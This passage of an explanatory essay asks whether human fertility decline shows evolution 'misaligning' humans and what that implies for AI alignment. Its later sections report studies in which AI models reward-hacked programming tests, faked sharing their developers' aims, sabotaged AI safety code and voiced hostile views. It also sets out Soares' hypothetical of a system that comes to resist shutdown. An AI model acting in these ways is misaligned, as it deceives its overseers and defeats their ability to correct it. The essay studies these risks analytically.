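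A forum writer called TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the population shrinks. In a group of 200 animals, for example, 100 might carry a gene that harms every animal but harms its carriers slightly less, so that the carriers leave 99 offspring and the others leave 90. The gene's share rises from 50 to 52 per cent while the population falls from 200 to 189. If the harm continues, selection can spread the gene until the species dies out.

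Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that is too successful in this way can fail in the long run. TekhneMakre thought selection between species had contributed very little to human evolution compared with selection among individuals.

They continued the debate in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre raised a more important objection. TekhneMakre argued that people developed technology for their own reasons, and their numbers grew because it made them powerful. On this view, we should judge what people want by what they do when they have a choice, and TekhneMakre thought that very few then try to spread their genes. Cannell pointed to a few men who had gone to great lengths to father children by donating sperm, some of them breaking the law. He also argued that a brain running on 20 watts has to rely on proxies, because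 working out the best way to spread its genes would take far too much computation.

England's history supports TekhneMakre on this point. Its population multiplied because deaths fell, not because women had more children. People wanted to stay alive for many reasons, so this growth doesn't show that they wanted more descendants. One of Cannell's readers noted that world fertility was still above replacement, but that may no longer be true.

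Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, makes a broader version of Cannell's argument. She suggests that natural selection favours whatever goes on existing, and that humanity might do this extremely well by spreading to other galaxies. A reader replied that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that people pursue them. For the same reason, developers could be optimistic if they wanted only an AI that kept itself running, but they want much more from it.

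Cannell's optimism about AI also depends on there being many AI systems. He accepts that some people's wants serve fitness much better than others', but expects these differences to average out across a population. If a single system suddenly took over the world, he says, the comparison would no longer hold and disaster would be more likely.

Averaging helps only when errors point in different directions. If a hundred thermometers all read two degrees too high, their average is also two degrees too high. Births have fallen across very different countries, so people's departures from fitness don't cancel out. AI systems trained by similar methods on similar data could also share a fault.

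### Does training work like selection?

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the third step of the argument. Selection affects a person's brain indirectly, by changing genes that influence what the brain finds rewarding and how it learns. The person then learns from experience. AI developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network they will use.

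Pope therefore objects to treating the ancestral environment as humanity's training and modern life as a test of what it learned. A woman in Seoul learned her values in modern Korea, not among hunter-gatherers, so on Pope's account she resembles a new AI system trained on different data rather than an old system in an unfamiliar place.

The cultural explanation for small families supports Pope. If Korean women wanted fewer children than their mothers because they had learned different things, the change is weak evidence about how a system with fixed aims behaves in a new environment. But people can also change as adults. British births fell soon after the trial of Bradlaugh and Besant, so the couples having fewer children had grown up before it. An AI system that kept learning after its release could change in a similar way.

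Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which passes on some of the learning that other animals lose when they die. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and calculates that if people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI training has no comparable loss of learning to overcome, so he sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump. He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research.

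Pope concludes that evolution shouldn't be used even as an illustration in forecasts of AI. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope is right that evolution is poor evidence about how fast AI will advance. But Hubinger and colleagues' point applies to any process in which a system is judged by its results, because two different aims can produce the same results during training.

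Developers can also correct a system as they go, whereas selection can only make small genetic changes from one generation to the next. Pope considered eight methods for making AI systems behave well and eleven recent advances in ability, and expected no advance to make any of the methods fail catastrophically. He was judging the systems of 2023, though, and didn't test all the combinations.

Soares agrees that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had, but he worries that they won't notice it in time. He imagines a company whose system lets its operators shut it down in every game and answers moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy, but the system later becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down. Fertility is a mild parallel. Parents could see the benefits of a small family, but researchers needed almost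 a century of Swedish records to show that those benefits didn't lead to more descendants.

AI developers also have an advantage that selection lacked. Selection couldn't make early humans want fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current AI systems learn very early what helpfulness and honesty mean, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that genes can't ensure that every adult has a particular highly abstract goal, whatever their upbringing. Training adjusts the whole network, so selection's failure to instill such a goal is weak evidence that training would fail too.

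People's indifference to fitness shows that knowing a concept doesn't mean caring about it. But people learned about fitness long after selection had shaped what they want. An AI system can understand honesty while its developers are still shaping what it pursues, so this part of the comparison probably makes alignment look harder than it is.

### How much can the fertility evidence support?

The human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce agents that pursue another, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. This is clear even without data on birth rates, since few people would give up enjoying food or music to have more grandchildren. The fertility evidence adds that the gap between what was selected for and what people pursue can grow as they become richer and better informed.

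Even if humans don't maximise fitness, it doesn't follow that an AI would treat human values as people treat fitness, or that this would be a disaster. Soares treats these as separate claims. He believes an AI that cared about human values only as much as people care about fitness would produce a bad future, but accepts that this is more open to argument.

Most people still have children, so their preferences serve fitness to some extent. But a partial shortfall can compound over generations. If women have 0.9 children each and replacement requires 2.1, each generation is 43 per cent as large as the one before, and the fifth generation after today's would be 1.4 per cent as large as today's. An AI's neglect of human values might grow in this way or stay small, and we can't infer which from birth rates.

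The human case is also weak evidence of how often training goes wrong. Soares calls it "the one real example of intelligence being developed", and a single example barely constrains an estimate of the failure rate. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would expect failure half the time, and after one failure would expect it two thirds of the time. Someone who began as if she had already seen two failures in 20 cases would raise her estimate only from 10 to 14 per cent. The 131 countries and areas with fertility below 2.1 aren't separate examples, because they all contain the same species and people copy one another across borders.

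The case is weaker still as a model of how an AI would go wrong, because each explanation for small families suggests a different danger. If Kaplan is right, developers should worry most about rewarding something that stops correlating with what they want. If contraception was the main cause, they should worry about new tools that let a system get its reward without doing its job. If people had small families because they copied one another, developers should watch what their systems learn from other systems and from users.

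The case also doesn't show that more intelligent agents move further from the objective that shaped them. Swedish men with the highest intelligence scores had slightly more children than those with average scores. Differences within a human population may be a poor guide to the effects of a large jump in ability, but these don't support the idea that intelligence itself makes people abandon reproduction.

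### What trained systems have done

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers no longer need to rely on evolution to predict how AI will behave, because they can now train AI systems and test them in new conditions. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005. Relying on it now would be like estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million, when there is evidence about the war itself.

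In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going for the coin.

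This experiment is much better evidence about AI than the fall in births, because Langosco and colleagues chose the reward, kept the trained agent the same and moved only the coin. They found that putting the coin in random places in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. The correction was easy because they already knew which two aims to separate.

Unlike CoinRun agents, language models have a great deal of information about what their developers want. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave some harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of these questions. When the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate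 purpose, such as a computer security class, this didn't happen.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of reward more directly later that year. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward, such as making a program report that all tests had passed without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do other things the researchers hadn't rewarded. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Further training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted more independently.

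These failures look quite different from a couple's decision to stop at two children. The couple may be following old desires in new conditions, or may have learned new desires from their neighbours. The models learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaved badly in many other ways.

The most effective remedies were also unlike anything selection could do. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same with or without this instruction, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. This supports Pope's view that developers can shape a system in ways selection couldn't, although the developers first had to discover the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so we can't infer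 from the 12 per cent figure how often ordinary training would lead a model to sabotage its developers' work.
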